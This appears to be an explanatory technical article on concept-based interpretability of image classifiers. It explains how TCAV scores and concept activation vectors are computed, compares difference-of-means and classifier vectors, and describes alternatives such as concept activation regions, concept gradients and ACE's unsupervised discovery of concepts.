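# Describing What an Image Network Has Learned with Concept Vectors and Grids of Example Images

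## What it means to describe a network by its concepts

Concept-based explanation is a family of methods for describing what a trained image network has learned. An image classifier takes a photograph and returns a label such as "zebra" or "fire engine". It learns to do this from labelled photographs, and nobody writes down the rules it follows. A concept-based explanation uses visual properties that people recognise, such as stripes or a wheel, to describe how the classifier handles a whole class of images, usually with pictures of those properties. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced TCAV (Testing with Concept Activation Vectors), which tests concepts that a person supplies. *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* (Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues, 2019) introduced ACE (Automated Concept-based Explanation), which finds concepts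 without anyone naming them first. Most later work builds on one of these two methods.

### From pixels to logits

A digital photograph is a list of numbers giving the brightness of each colour at each pixel. A neural network passes this list through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by weights set during training, adds the results, applies a simple non-linear step, and passes on a new list. The list that a layer produces for one input is that layer's activation. A layer with 8 rows, 8 columns and 2,048 channels (a channel holds one filter's responses across the picture) produces 131,072 numbers for every photograph. The layers add no new information. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) describes them as transforming the picture until a linear classifier at the end, which can only weight numbers and add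 them up, can tell the classes apart.

The network finishes by computing one raw score per class, called a logit. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities by raising the constant *e* to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of the results over all classes. If the logits for zebra, horse and cab are 4, 2 and 1, the probability of zebra is about 84%. If the horse logit falls to 0 and the other two stay the same, the probability of zebra rises to about 94%, although the evidence for a zebra has not changed. For this reason, *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) uses the raw class scores, and the methods discussed here mostly do the same.

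A gradient is a list of rates: for each number going in, how fast does the output change when that number alone goes up a little? For a class score *S* and a particular image *I₀*, Simonyan and colleagues write the network's behaviour near that image as

$$S(I) \approx w^T I + b$$

where *w* is the gradient at *I₀* and *b* is a constant. The true function is far from linear, so the approximation holds only for small changes. Nothing ties the gradient to pixels, either. The layers that come after some middle layer are themselves a function from that layer's activation to the logit, so one can equally ask how the zebra logit would respond to a small change in the activation. TCAV asks exactly that.

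We can treat an activation as a point. Two numbers fix a point on a map, and three fix a point in a room. We can't draw a point fixed by 131,072 numbers, but we can still calculate distance and direction with the same arithmetic. Photographs with similar activations lie close together, and ACE relies on this when it groups image patches. An arrow from one point towards another gives a direction. TCAV relies on being able to move any photograph's activation a short way in that direction and see how the logit changes.

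The assumption that directions in this space correspond to concepts a person would recognise is known as the linear representation hypothesis. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) distinguish a strong version, on which networks represent every feature they use as a direction, from a weak one that claims this only for some features. The strong version has clear counterexamples, mostly in language models, some of which arrange the days of the week in a circle. The weak version is more plausible but hard to refute, and evidence for one concept in one model gives little support for it in other concepts or models.

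*Do vision models know that three is three?* (Sonthalia, Uselis and Oh, 2026) tests this fairly directly for vision, using 46 models and ten changes of concept, such as "two" to "three" or "clean" to "dirty". Within one kind of picture, such as handwritten digits, it matches images of twos with images of threes so that the paired activations lie as close together as possible, then checks whether the arrows from twos to their matched threes point the same way. They agreed more than chance would predict in 99.1% of cases. When the direction from one kind of picture was tried on another, for example from digits to photographs of raised fingers, agreement beat chance in only 52.2% of cases. This rate varied widely between concepts. It was 99.3% for "dog" to "horse", where the animal's shape survives the move from photograph to sketch, and 18.3% for "dry" to "wet".

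The results also depended on how the model was trained. For the change from "two" to "three", a model trained on class labels failed in 8 of 12 pairings of picture types, while a CLIP model, trained to match images with their captions, failed in none. TCAV and ACE were first demonstrated on networks trained on class labels, so a direction learned from striped fabric may work well for striped fabric but miss the stripes on an animal. Sonthalia and colleagues also caution that a linear classifier can separate two sets of images even where no single consistent direction leads from one set to the other. This caution applies particularly to TCAV, which gets its directions from a linear classifier.

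### One picture or a whole class

The older way of explaining an image network starts from a single prediction. Suppose a classifier correctly labels a photograph of a zebra. Simonyan and colleagues compute the gradient of the zebra score with respect to every pixel, drop the signs, keep the largest value among the colour channels, and display the result as brightness in an image called a saliency map. The method needs only one backward pass through the network and no labels beyond those used in training, which partly explains its popularity. Small changes to the brightest pixels would change the score most, and in this photograph those pixels might cover the zebra's flank.

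That tells us which part of the photograph affected the network's output, but not what about the flank mattered. It could have been the stripes, the high contrast, the horse-like outline or the short hair. De Santis, Campi and colleagues (2024), in *Visual-TCAV*, make the same point with a golf ball, where a saliency map cannot show whether the network relied on the dimples or the round shape. Even if stripes did explain the output for this photograph, the map would not show whether they matter in other photographs.

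A saliency map is therefore a local explanation, meaning one that concerns a single input. A global explanation concerns a whole class, such as whether stripes matter for zebras in general. Hinns and Martens (2025), in *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification*, think people cannot get a global explanation by looking through many maps by hand, especially when the behaviour of interest is rare. They cite the photo collection PASCAL VOC, where roughly 20% of the training images of horses carried a watermark and networks learned to rely on it. The watermark is easy to miss among many maps, and even harder to spot when its position varies between images.

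However, a global score for a whole class summarises many images, and De Santis and colleagues warn that it may not match the basis of any particular prediction. Hinns and Martens criticise global methods for often overlooking occasional shortcuts like the one in the horse images. Someone investigating why a medical network misread one scan needs a local explanation, and a high class-wide score for the right clinical sign would be falsely reassuring.

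### Two ways to state a concept

A global explanation in terms of concepts needs a definition of a concept, though Ghorbani and colleagues concede that a precise one is hard to give. In *Concept-Based Explanations in Computer Vision*, Lee, Mikriukov and colleagues (2024) count any notion that people can describe in natural language as a concept. They observe that in practice a concept pairs something a person can understand, usually a set of examples, with something in the network's activation space, usually a direction or a cluster of points. Of the two founding methods, one starts from the part a person can understand and the other from the activation space.

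A person using TCAV starts by choosing example images of a concept. Kim and colleagues say one can collect pictures of hairstyles and textures to ask about "curly", and for some of their tests 30 pictures from a search engine were enough. The concept needn't be one of the network's classes or appear in its training data, so a doctor can ask about a clinical sign that the network never had a label for. TCAV's weakness is that it covers only the concepts that somebody thinks to test. Ghorbani and colleagues object that the possible concepts are unlimited and that people may pick the wrong ones.

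ACE uses the network's activations to find candidate concepts. It cuts the images of a class into patches, passes each patch through the network, and groups patches whose activations are close together. Each group is one candidate. This can reveal properties that nobody would have thought to test, but the groups are unnamed, so a person still has to work out what each one depicts.

Two image collections, ImageNet and Broden, come up throughout this literature. Most of the networks were trained on ImageNet. The version Simonyan and colleagues used has 1.2 million training photographs sorted into 1,000 classes, though Kisel, Volkov and colleagues found in *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset* (2025) that some of its labels are wrong and some of its classes overlap. Broden, which Zhou, Bau and colleagues describe in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*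 (2017), merges several older collections and labels 1,197 concepts (scenes, objects, parts, materials, textures and colours). Many of these are labelled pixel by pixel, so a black pixel on a cat's leg counts as "cat", "leg" and "black". Broden provides ready-made examples for TCAV and human-labelled concepts to compare with those that ACE finds.

Whether a concept is supplied by a person or discovered by an algorithm, explanations usually present it with pictures. Its direction is a list of many thousands of numbers, which a reader can't interpret by looking at them. A word would be shorter, but a discovered group doesn't have one yet, and the word for a supplied concept can be broader than its examples. A "striped" set containing only shirts, for instance, defines something narrower than "striped". Ghorbani and colleagues show several patches per concept, each next to the photograph it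 came from, so that a viewer can see the patch in context.

They also set out three requirements for a concept-based explanation:

- **Meaningfulness.** An example of the concept should mean something on its own, and different people should attach similar meanings to it. A single pixel fails; a patch of striped hide passes.
- **Coherency.** Examples of one concept should look like each other and unlike examples of other concepts.
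- **Importance.** A concept is important for a class if its presence is necessary for correctly predicting the images in that class.

Ghorbani and colleagues offer these as a starting point and don't claim that the list is complete. Their importance criterion requires a concept to be necessary, but ACE does not measure necessity directly when it ranks concepts. It uses the TCAV score, which measures how often a small move towards the concept would raise the class logit. A concept can score highly without being necessary. For example, stripes might raise the zebra logit in a network that would still recognise a zebra from its outline if the stripes were painted over.

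### Encoded, used, understood

Someone who says that a network "knows about stripes" may be making any of three claims. The evidence for each claim comes from different experiments, and their results do not always agree.

To test whether a network encodes a concept such as stripes, researchers usually train a linear classifier on a layer's activations and check whether it can pick out striped images it has not seen before. Success shows that the activations contain the information, but a good deal of information is there regardless of what the network does. *What shapes feature representations?* (2020) reports experiments on networks trained to classify images by shape or by texture. Before training, when the weights were random, a classifier could already decode both features from the activations because the pixels contained them. Training made the feature that the task did not need harder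 to decode, but a classifier could still decode it better than chance.

Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, argue that researchers have repeatedly treated evidence that a system encodes information as evidence that it uses that information, first in neuroscience and then in work on vision networks. Early studies found individual units that responded to recognisable objects, but later experiments showed that how selectively a unit responds is a poor guide to how much the task depends on it. Some recognisable units did matter when researchers manipulated them, so it isn't safe to assume that such units are unimportant either. Hu and colleagues recommend removing or changing the information and checking whether the later computation changes as expected. In language models, however, other components sometimes compensate for a part that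 a researcher has removed, and a small effect then understates how much the intact model relied on that part.

If the gradient shows that moving an activation slightly towards "striped" would raise the zebra logit, then the later layers respond to that direction, which a decoding test can't establish. But this change is small and hypothetical, and it may lead to activations that no real photograph would produce. The direction may also represent something besides stripes.

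People can form a false belief from an accurate explanation. Kim and colleagues raised this concern about saliency maps after an experiment in which people drew wrong conclusions from them with some confidence, and it applies to image grids too. Ghorbani and colleagues acknowledge that things a network represents as similar may not seem similar to humans. For example, most people who see a grid of eight patches of zebra hide will say the concept is "stripes". But the patches also share strong contrast, a lack of colour and a certain scale, and any of these could be what made their activations similar. Viewers can't tell from the grid alone, and they probably won't feel any need to check.

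## How TCAV turns example images into a concept score

TCAV uses a person's example images to compute a score between 0 and 1 for one concept, one class and one layer of the network. The score is the fraction of the class's images for which a very small move towards the concept in the layer's activations would raise the class's logit. Much of the later work on the method concerns which direction best represents the concept.

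### From example images to a vector

The analyst collects a set of images that show the concept, such as photographs of striped fabric, and a set of random photographs for comparison. The analyst then passes this probe dataset through the trained network, without changing the network, and records each image's activation at a chosen layer *l*. Kim and colleagues write the activation of an image *x* as $f_l(x)$. The activation has separate values for each position in the image, so the same stripes produce different activations in a corner and in the centre.

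The next step is to train a linear classifier to tell the two groups of points apart. For an activation *a* it computes

$$w \cdot a + b$$

where *w* is a list of weights, *b* is a constant, and the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding up the products. A positive result means "concept" and a negative one means "random". The points where the result is exactly zero form the boundary between the two answers, which is a line in two dimensions, a plane in three and a hyperplane in more. Drawn as an arrow, *w* meets this boundary at a right angle and points to the concept side. Such an arrow is the boundary's normal. Scaled to length 1, it is the concept activation vector, $v_C^l$, for concept *C* at layer *l*.

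### From the vector to a score

Kim and colleagues write $h_{l,k}$ for the function that leads from an activation at layer *l* to the logit of class *k*, and define the concept sensitivity of an image as

$$S_{C,k,l}(x) = \lim_{\epsilon \to 0} \frac{h_{l,k}(f_l(x) + \epsilon v_C^l) - h_{l,k}(f_l(x))}{\epsilon} = \nabla h_{l,k}(f_l(x)) \cdot v_C^l$$

The expression in the middle is the change in the logit when the activation moves by a tiny amount ε along the CAV, divided by ε. It equals the expression on the right, which is the dot product of the CAV and the gradient of the logit with respect to the activation, so the value can be computed without moving the activation.

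The TCAV score is the fraction of the class's images, $X_k$, for which this sensitivity is positive:

$$\text{TCAV} = \frac{|\{x \in X_k : S_{C,k,l}(x) > 0\}|}{|X_k|}$$

Suppose a layer produces only two numbers, the CAV for "striped" is (1, 0), and we have five photographs of zebras. Since the CAV's second entry is 0, each photograph's sensitivity is the first entry of its gradient.

| Zebra image | Gradient of the zebra logit | Sensitivity to "striped" | Positive? |
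|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.8, −0.2) | 0.8 | yes |
| 2 | (0.1, 0.5) | 0.1 | yes |
| 3 | (−0.05, 0.9) | −0.05 | no |
| 4 | (0.4, 0.3) | 0.4 | yes |
| 5 | (−0.3, 0.1) | −0.3 | no |

Three of the five sensitivities are positive, so the TCAV score is 3/5, or 0.6.

### What a score of 3/5 means

For three of these zebras, a small push towards "striped" would raise the zebra logit. The score doesn't reflect how much the logit would rise. Image 1 is eight times as sensitive as image 2, but each counts once. If image 1's sensitivity fell from 0.8 to 0.001, the score would stay at 3/5, but if image 3's sensitivity rose from −0.05 to 0.01, the score would rise to 4/5. Kim and colleagues mention that one could use a measure that takes size into account. One such measure is the average sensitivity, which is 0.19 here.

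The gradient describes how the later layers would respond to a change, so it can be positive for an image with no visible stripes and negative for an image full of them. The score therefore doesn't show whether the zebras have stripes, and finding out how often a concept appears in a class requires a different measurement.

In *α-TCAV*, Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026) interpret a score near 1 as a mostly positive influence, near 0.5 as neutral, and near 0 as mostly negative. This is a reasonable guide, with two exceptions. A score of 0.5 could come from a concept that hardly matters to any image, or from one that strongly helps half of the images and strongly hurts the rest. Also, as Schnoor and colleagues point out, a sensitivity of exactly zero does not count as positive, so a network unaffected by the concept would score 0, the same as one in which the concept always counted against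 the class.

The choice of layer can also force an extreme score. The last hidden layer usually feeds into the logits through a single linear step, so the gradient is the same for every image. Every image then has the same sensitivity, and the score has to be 0 or 1. *Concept Gradient* (Bai, Ravikumar and colleagues, 2022) leaves this layer out of one of its tests of CAVs for that reason.

### Relative concepts and the significance test

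CAVs for related concepts often point in similar directions. If we train one CAV on brown hair against random photographs and another on black hair against random photographs, both will largely separate hair from everything else. Kim and colleagues therefore also use relative CAVs, for which the negative images show a competing concept. A classifier trained on brown hair against black hair can't use what the two sets share to tell them apart. With three textures, the negative set for "striped" can be all the dotted and meshed images. Many of the results in their paper use relative CAVs. With a relative CAV, a high score for "striped" means that the logit would rise with a move towards stripes and away from dots and mesh, and the rise could be due to the move away from dots and mesh.

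Any two sets of images produce a CAV, even two sets of random photographs, and every CAV produces a score. To guard against meaningless ones, Kim and colleagues repeat the procedure many times, typically 500, each time with a different batch of random images. They then run a two-sided t-test on the scores. In its standard form, the test compares the distance between the average score and 0.5 with the scatter of the runs:

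$$t = \frac{\bar{T} - 0.5}{s / \sqrt{n}}$$

Here $\bar{T}$ is the average score, *s* is the standard deviation of the scores and *n* is the number of runs. The test is two-sided, so a consistently low average counts as well as a consistently high one. A Bonferroni correction makes false alarms less likely by dividing the significance threshold by the number of hypotheses. The divisor is 2 in this case, so a threshold of 5% would become 2.5%.

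The test does remove some misleading results. In GoogLeNet, one of the ImageNet classifiers that Kim and colleagues studied, the concept "dotted" received high scores for zebras at one middle layer. The test rejected the CAVs that produced those scores, and among the CAVs that passed, "striped" always ranked as the most important concept for zebras.

With 500 runs, however, a small difference from 0.5 is enough to pass the test. If the scores have a standard deviation of 0.2, an average of 0.53 gives a *t* of about 3.4, well beyond the threshold. A significant result means that the average differs reliably from 0.5, but it may still be very close to 0.5, and the scores may vary a good deal from run to run. The test also can't detect CAVs that point in the same wrong direction in every run.

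### Which layers encode a concept

The linear classifier gives a second result, its accuracy on images left out of its training. Schnoor and colleagues use this accuracy to test whether the network encodes the concept, and the TCAV score to test whether the network uses it.

Kim and colleagues measured the accuracy at each layer on a held-out set one third the size of the training set. Accuracy was high throughout the network for simple concepts such as colours, and rose towards the later layers for more complex ones such as objects and people. This fits the usual account of image networks, in which early layers respond to edges and colours and later layers combine them.

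In *FastCAV*, Schmalwasser, Penzel and colleagues (2025) tracked texture concepts while training a ResNet50, a common 50-layer image network, on ImageNet. After every pass through the training data, they computed CAVs at the end of each of the network's four blocks. Accuracy on the textures rose with the network's own accuracy, and both jumped sharply whenever the training schedule cut the learning rate. The early and middle blocks were more likely to learn textures than the last one. In a ranking of textures by how early and how well the network learned them, "wave" came first in the first block and 32nd in the last, while "lined" stayed near the top throughout.

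Comparing accuracy across layers requires caution for two reasons. First, a classifier can decode some properties even from an untrained network, so high accuracy in an early layer may have little to do with training. Second, accuracy depends on the number of dimensions. With 60 images in a space of 131,072 dimensions, a linear classifier can almost always separate the training images perfectly, whatever they show, so accuracy has to be measured on held-out images. Crabbé and van der Schaar (2022), in *Concept Activation Regions*, add that linear separation tends to be easier in the early layers, which usually have more dimensions, and often loses accuracy once the number of dimensions falls to about the number of examples. A drop in accuracy in a late layer may therefore mean only that a straight boundary no longer separates the concept well, even though the layer still distinguishes it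 in some other way.

### Ways to compute the vector

Kim and colleagues ask for a linear classifier but don't insist on a particular kind, and there are several to choose from. The most common is the linear support vector machine (SVM). With labels $t_i$ of +1 for concept images and −1 for random ones, it finds the weights that minimise

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \max\left(0,\ 1 - t_i(w \cdot a_i + b)\right) + \lambda \lVert w \rVert$$

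The first term penalises points that lie on the wrong side of the boundary or too close to it. The second keeps the weights small, which widens the gap between the groups. The analyst chooses λ to balance the two. Logistic regression instead turns $w \cdot a + b$ into a probability that the image shows the concept, and finds the weights that make the actual labels most likely.

A much simpler method needs no classifier at all. We can average the activations of the concept images, average those of the random images, and take the arrow from the second average to the first:

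$$v \propto \mu_C - \mu_N$$

FastCAV, the method that Schmalwasser and colleagues propose, takes the arrow from the average of all the images to the average of the concept images. With $n_C$ concept images and $n_N$ random ones, a line of algebra gives

$$\mu_C - \mu_{all} = \frac{n_N}{n_C + n_N}(\mu_C - \mu_N)$$

The fraction only changes the vector's length. FastCAV and the difference of means give the same vector once both are scaled to length 1, so the choice is between that vector and one from a trained classifier.

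FastCAV is much faster than the SVM. Schmalwasser and colleagues used 60 concept images from Broden and 60 random images from ImageNet for each CAV. For Inception-v3, another widely used ImageNet classifier, FastCAV took an average of 0.4 seconds per vector and the SVM took 44.7. At 500 runs for one concept at one layer, FastCAV would take about three minutes and the SVM more than six hours. Across all the models where they could time both methods, FastCAV was 46.4 times faster on average and 63.6 times faster at most. They have no figures for an eighth model because the SVM computations would have taken more than four days. They recommend at least 60 examples per concept, twice as many as Kim and colleagues used in some of their tests.

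FastCAV also classified images slightly more accurately than the SVM on six of the seven models where both ran, for example 95% against 93% on Inception-v3. Schmalwasser and colleagues give a theoretical reason why the two methods' vectors should agree. If the activations of both groups follow bell-shaped distributions with the same spread in every direction, FastCAV gives the same vector as Fisher discriminant analysis, an older method for separating two groups. An SVM gives the vector that Fisher's method would find from only the support vectors, the points nearest the boundary. In very high dimensions, a large share of the points are support vectors. The researchers acknowledge that these assumptions are strong.

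In practice the vectors were similar but not identical. Their average cosine similarity, which is 1 for two arrows in the same direction and 0 for two at right angles, was between 0.81 and 0.90 depending on the model, or an angle of roughly 26 to 36 degrees. Even smaller angles can change the score in the example with five zebras. Turning the CAV by 4 degrees towards the second axis makes image 3's sensitivity positive and raises the score to 4/5. Turning it 12 degrees the other way makes image 2's sensitivity negative and lowers the score to 2/5. The effect seems to be smaller on real networks, at least in the cases that Schmalwasser and colleagues show. In GoogLeNet, both methods ranked "polka-dotted" and "striped" above "zigzagged" for ladybirds. The researchers suggest that the stripes may come from blades of grass in the photographs.

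### Why the best separator can point the wrong way

Two vectors with similar classification accuracy may not work equally well for TCAV. A classifier is trained to separate two groups of images, while TCAV needs the direction in which an activation moves when the concept appears. *Navigating Neural Space* (Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues, 2025) shows that these directions can differ, and that the classifier's direction is often the wrong one for TCAV.

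Pahde and colleagues build on an observation from brain imaging that a classifier's weights reflect other things in the data as well as the signal of interest. They call these other things distractors, a term that covers both random noise and the signals of unrelated concepts.

They demonstrate the problem with activations that have two numbers each. The concept adds 1 to the first number and doesn't change the second, so the true concept direction is (1, 0). Each point also has independent noise with variance σ² in each number, plus a random disturbance along the direction (sin τ, cos τ). At τ = 45°, the disturbance shifts both numbers by the same amount.

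The second number now contains nothing about the concept, but it is still useful to a classifier, because it reveals how large the disturbance was. Subtracting it from the first number cancels most of the disturbance and leaves the concept easier to see. The best separating weights therefore have a negative second entry. Pahde and colleagues derive the direction with the least noise as

$$w \propto \left(1,\ -\frac{\sin\tau\cos\tau}{\sigma^2 + \cos^2\tau}\right)$$

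With τ = 45° and σ² = 0.1, this gives (1, −0.83), which is about 40 degrees away from the true direction. Logistic regression provably favours the less noisy direction on average, and an SVM does too once it has enough examples. The difference of means gives the true direction, (1, 0), because the disturbance is unrelated to the concept and averages out in both groups.

Scale causes a similar error. If we multiply the first number by 1,000 for every image, the concept's effect on that number becomes 1,000 times larger. But logistic regression makes the corresponding weight 1,000 times smaller, because the smaller weight now separates the images equally well. Its vector therefore points less in the direction of the number that the concept affects most. Rescaling the activations before training reduces the error, but Pahde and colleagues note that people who compute CAVs commonly skip this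 step.

To show how this affects TCAV, they take a simple linear network whose gradient is (1, −1) for every image, and a concept whose true direction is (1, 1). The dot product of the two is 0, so the concept has no effect on the network's output. The difference of means gives a sensitivity of 0 whichever way the disturbance points, but the SVM's sensitivity can be positive or negative, depending on the disturbance. Since the gradient is the same everywhere, even a slight tilt in the SVM's vector gives every image a sensitivity of the same sign, so the TCAV score becomes 0 or 1 for a concept that has no effect. More runs would not reveal the mistake, because the same disturbance would tilt the vector the same way each time, and the result would pass the t-test.

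Pahde and colleagues call the difference of means a pattern-CAV and the classifier's vector a filter-CAV. The name comes from a more general definition. A filter-CAV predicts the concept label from the activations, whereas a pattern-CAV predicts the activations from the label. If *A* holds one activation per row, *t* holds the labels and **1** is a column of ones, the pattern-CAV is the vector *h* that minimises

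$$\lVert A - t h^\top - \mathbf{1} b^\top \rVert_F$$

that is, the total error when we reconstruct every activation from nothing but its label. When a label can only be "concept" or "not concept", the solution is exactly the difference of means.

#### Tests on trained networks

For real networks, they created image pairs that differ only in the concept. They added a printed timestamp to photographs of skin lesions from the ISIC2019 collection, brightened X-rays of children's hands, and swapped single body parts on computer-generated birds. The true direction for each pair is the activation with the concept minus the activation without it. Pattern-CAVs lay closer to the true directions than SVM vectors did on all three datasets and in all 13 convolutional layers of VGG16, an older image network, although the SVM was better at separating the images.

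This comparison somewhat favours the pattern-CAV. Averaging the true directions over a set of pairs gives the average activation with the concept minus the average without it, and the pattern-CAV is also a difference of averages. The definition of the true direction is still sensible, since TCAV is meant to measure what happens when the concept is added, but other kinds of evidence are more convincing.

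Pahde and colleagues built ten classes of generated birds, each with a single defining part, such as a yellow beak of a certain shape, and chose all other parts at random. A network that classifies these birds correctly has to use the defining part, so the TCAV score for that part should be far from 0.5. For VGG16 and EfficientNet-B0, pattern-CAVs gave scores as far from 0.5 as possible, while the various filter-CAVs gave scores closer to 0.5. For some wing concepts in VGG16, noise in the SVM vector outweighed the correct signal and made the sensitivity negative. With ResNet18, a smaller relative of ResNet50, every method gave the ideal result.

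Most of the filter-CAVs in this test classified unseen images with more than 90% accuracy, and nearly all the scores passed the t-test over 500 runs, so neither check shows that a CAV points in the right direction.

#### The band-aid test

ISIC2019 also has an unintended flaw. Some of its photographs show a band-aid next to the lesion, and a network trained to recognise skin cancer can learn to use it. Pahde and colleagues tried to remove this reliance on band-aids from several networks. They computed a CAV for "band-aid" and continued training with an added penalty, the square of the network's sensitivity along that CAV. If the CAV points in the wrong direction, the penalty reduces sensitivity to something else and the network continues to rely on the band-aid.

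They measured success in two ways. One was accuracy on test images that all contain the artefact, for which they pasted band-aids into clean photographs. The other was the share of relevance that falls on the artefact, according to a method that divides responsibility for a prediction among the pixels. For VGG16 the results were:

| Correction | Accuracy with timestamps | Relevance on timestamp | Accuracy with band-aids | Relevance on band-aid |
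|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.28 | 0.62 | 0.75 | 0.51 |
| SVM vector | 0.36 | 0.55 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| Pattern-CAV | 0.69 | 0.26 | 0.79 | 0.31 |

Before correction, about half of the relevance fell on the band-aid. The SVM vector barely changed this, while the pattern-CAV reduced it to 31%. Accuracy on images with band-aids hardly depended on the correction method, partly because the band-aids had not lowered it much. The planted timestamp lowered accuracy far more. In that case, the pattern-CAV raised accuracy from 28% to 69%, while the SVM vector raised it only to 36%.

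VGG16 is the most favourable case. In ResNet50, the relevance on the band-aid fell from 34% to 26% with the SVM and to 22% with the pattern-CAV. In EfficientNet-B0 and a vision transformer, it stayed the same with either vector. The choice of vector seems to matter most when the network relies heavily on the artefact.

These results make the difference of means the better default for TCAV, and it also takes the least computation. Pahde and colleagues still recommend a classifier's vector for deciding whether an image contains a concept, since the goal then is to separate images with the concept from images without it. However, the difference of means removes only distractors that are unrelated to the concept labels. If most of the "striped" images show animals and the random images don't, the difference will include "animal" along with "striped".

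### When a concept is not one direction

All of these estimators assume that a single direction can represent the concept. Crabbé and van der Schaar object that nothing in training forces a network to represent concepts that way. The network has to make its classes linearly separable because its final step is linear, but this requirement doesn't extend to the concepts we ask about later, which had no labels in training.

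Their example is a network that recognises tigers, lions, cows and zebras. Suppose it places the four classes at the corners of a square, with tigers at (1, 1), zebras at (−1, −1), lions at (1, −1) and cows at (−1, 1). A straight line can cut off any one corner, so each class is easy to separate from the rest. But the two striped animals are at opposite corners, so no straight line can separate them from the two plain ones. The difference of means also fails, because the striped and plain animals both average to (0, 0), which leaves no direction from one average to the other, even though the network clearly keeps the two groups apart.

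Crabbé and van der Schaar replace the concept vector with a region. They still train a support vector classifier, but with a radial kernel, so it classifies an activation by how close it is to known examples and its boundary can be curved. The area on the concept side of the boundary, which may be in several pieces, is the concept activation region (CAR). Their TCAR score is the fraction of a class's images whose activations fall inside this region.

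They tested this on handwritten digits, heartbeat recordings and photographs of birds, with 200 positive and 200 negative examples per concept. The curved boundaries classified new examples substantially better than straight ones, especially in the later layers. They also compared the TCAR and TCAV scores with the proportion of each class that shows the concept, according to human labels. The correlation was 1.00 for TCAR and 0.60 for TCAV on the digits, 0.99 and 0.74 on the heartbeats, and 0.86 and 0.52 on the birds. TCAV's errors included linking American crows with yellow wings and failing to link the digit 2 with curves.

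The accuracy results are good evidence that a straight boundary can miss a concept that the network encodes. The correlations are less of a problem for TCAV than they seem. TCAR counts how many images contain the concept as the network represents it, regardless of what the later layers do with it, so its score should match the human labels. TCAV is supposed to measure the response to a change, and a network may respond to a concept that few images of a class show, or not respond to one that they all show. A region can replace the CAV as a description of what a layer encodes, but it doesn't show what the network uses.

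Bai and colleagues keep the gradient and let the direction vary from image to image. They start with a copy of the network and fine-tune it on concept labels, so that it predicts how strongly an image shows the concept. Call this second model *g* and the original class output *f*. For a single concept, their concept gradient is

$$CG(x) = \frac{\nabla g(x) \cdot \nabla f(x)}{\lVert \nabla g(x) \rVert^2}$$

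where both gradients are with respect to the activation at the chosen layer. The formula follows from the chain rule. If both the concept and the class output depended on just one number, then the rate at which the output changes with the concept would be the output's rate of change divided by the concept's. With many numbers there are countless ways to change an activation so that the concept increases, and Bai and colleagues choose the smallest such change. If *g* is linear, its gradient is the same everywhere and plays the part of the CAV. The concept gradient then has the same sign as the ordinary sensitivity for every image, so counting positive values would give the same TCAV score.

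For a small network trained on sums of sine curves, where the correct answer is known exactly, the concept gradient had a mean squared error of 0.0036, compared with 0.035 for the best CAV. Bai and colleagues tested the methods on images of 200 bird species with 112 labelled attributes. They ranked the attributes by importance for each image and measured the percentage of those present that were in the top 30. In Inception-v3, this was 98% for the concept gradient and 73% for TCAV. The gap was wider or about the same in two other networks.

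The bird test has the same limitation as the TCAR correlations, because a method can score well by listing what is in the picture. When Bai and colleagues computed the gradients for all 112 attributes jointly, which takes the overlap between attributes into account, the share found in the top 30 fell from 98% to 31%. They conclude correctly that treating each attribute separately agrees better with human labels, but this doesn't show that the separate values describe the network better. Suppose the output is $x_0 + x_1$ and the two concepts are $x_0$ and $x_0 + 0.1x_1$. Both concepts look helpful when treated separately. Jointly, the output equals ten times the second concept minus nine times the first, so the first now counts against the class. Both results are correct, but the joint calculation holds the other concept fixed, while the separate one lets it change too.

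The concept gradient also requires fine-tuning a network, which takes a large set of labelled images rather than 30 or 60 pictures. This adds a second model, and Bai and colleagues warn that it may recognise the concept from information the original network doesn't use for its prediction. They try to limit this risk by fine-tuning as few layers as possible, stopping once accuracy on the concept no longer improves. A CAV is a cruder description, but it is built only from the activations of the network under study.

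## How ACE and later methods find concepts without labels

A person using TCAV to check a basketball classifier would probably collect pictures of balls and hoops, and might never think of players' jerseys, which ACE ranked as the most important concept for that class. Later methods mostly still group image patches by their activations, as ACE does, but change how they obtain the patches, turn activations into concepts, or measure importance.

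### The ACE algorithm

Ghorbani and colleagues applied ACE to Inception-v3 and 100 randomly chosen ImageNet classes. For each class, the procedure was:

1. Take 50 training images of the class.
2. Cut each image up three times, into 15, 50 and 80 patches, to capture objects, parts and textures. The algorithm for this step, SLIC, groups neighbouring pixels of similar colour.
3. Resize each patch to the network's full input size, with grey padding around it, and record its activation at a late layer called mixed_8.
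4. Sort the activations into 25 clusters with k-means.
5. Keep the 40 patches nearest the centre of each cluster, and drop clusters that are too small or come from too few images.
6. Compute a TCAV score for each remaining cluster, using its patches as the concept images.

K-means starts with 25 centres. It assigns every activation to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of the activations assigned to it, and repeats until the groups stop changing. Ghorbani and colleagues also tried two clustering methods that determine the number of groups automatically, but k-means followed by trimming gave the best results.

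ACE drops a cluster unless its patches come from more than half of the images, it has more than 50 patches from more than a quarter of the images, or it has more than 100 patches from any number of images. These patch counts must refer to the clusters before trimming, since none has more than 40 patches afterwards. The rules are meant to remove patterns that have little to do with the class, such as one kind of grass that fills a single photograph of a police van.

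ACE cuts about 7,250 patches from fifty images and keeps at most 1,000 after trimming, so its ranked list of concepts covers no more than 14% of the patches.

### Where ACE can go wrong

SLIC segments an image without recognizing objects, so it can return a patch that means nothing to a person or one that mixes several textures. Ghorbani and colleagues accepted this because SLIC is fast and works at any resolution, whereas the best neural networks for segmentation at the time needed more computation and mostly worked at one resolution.

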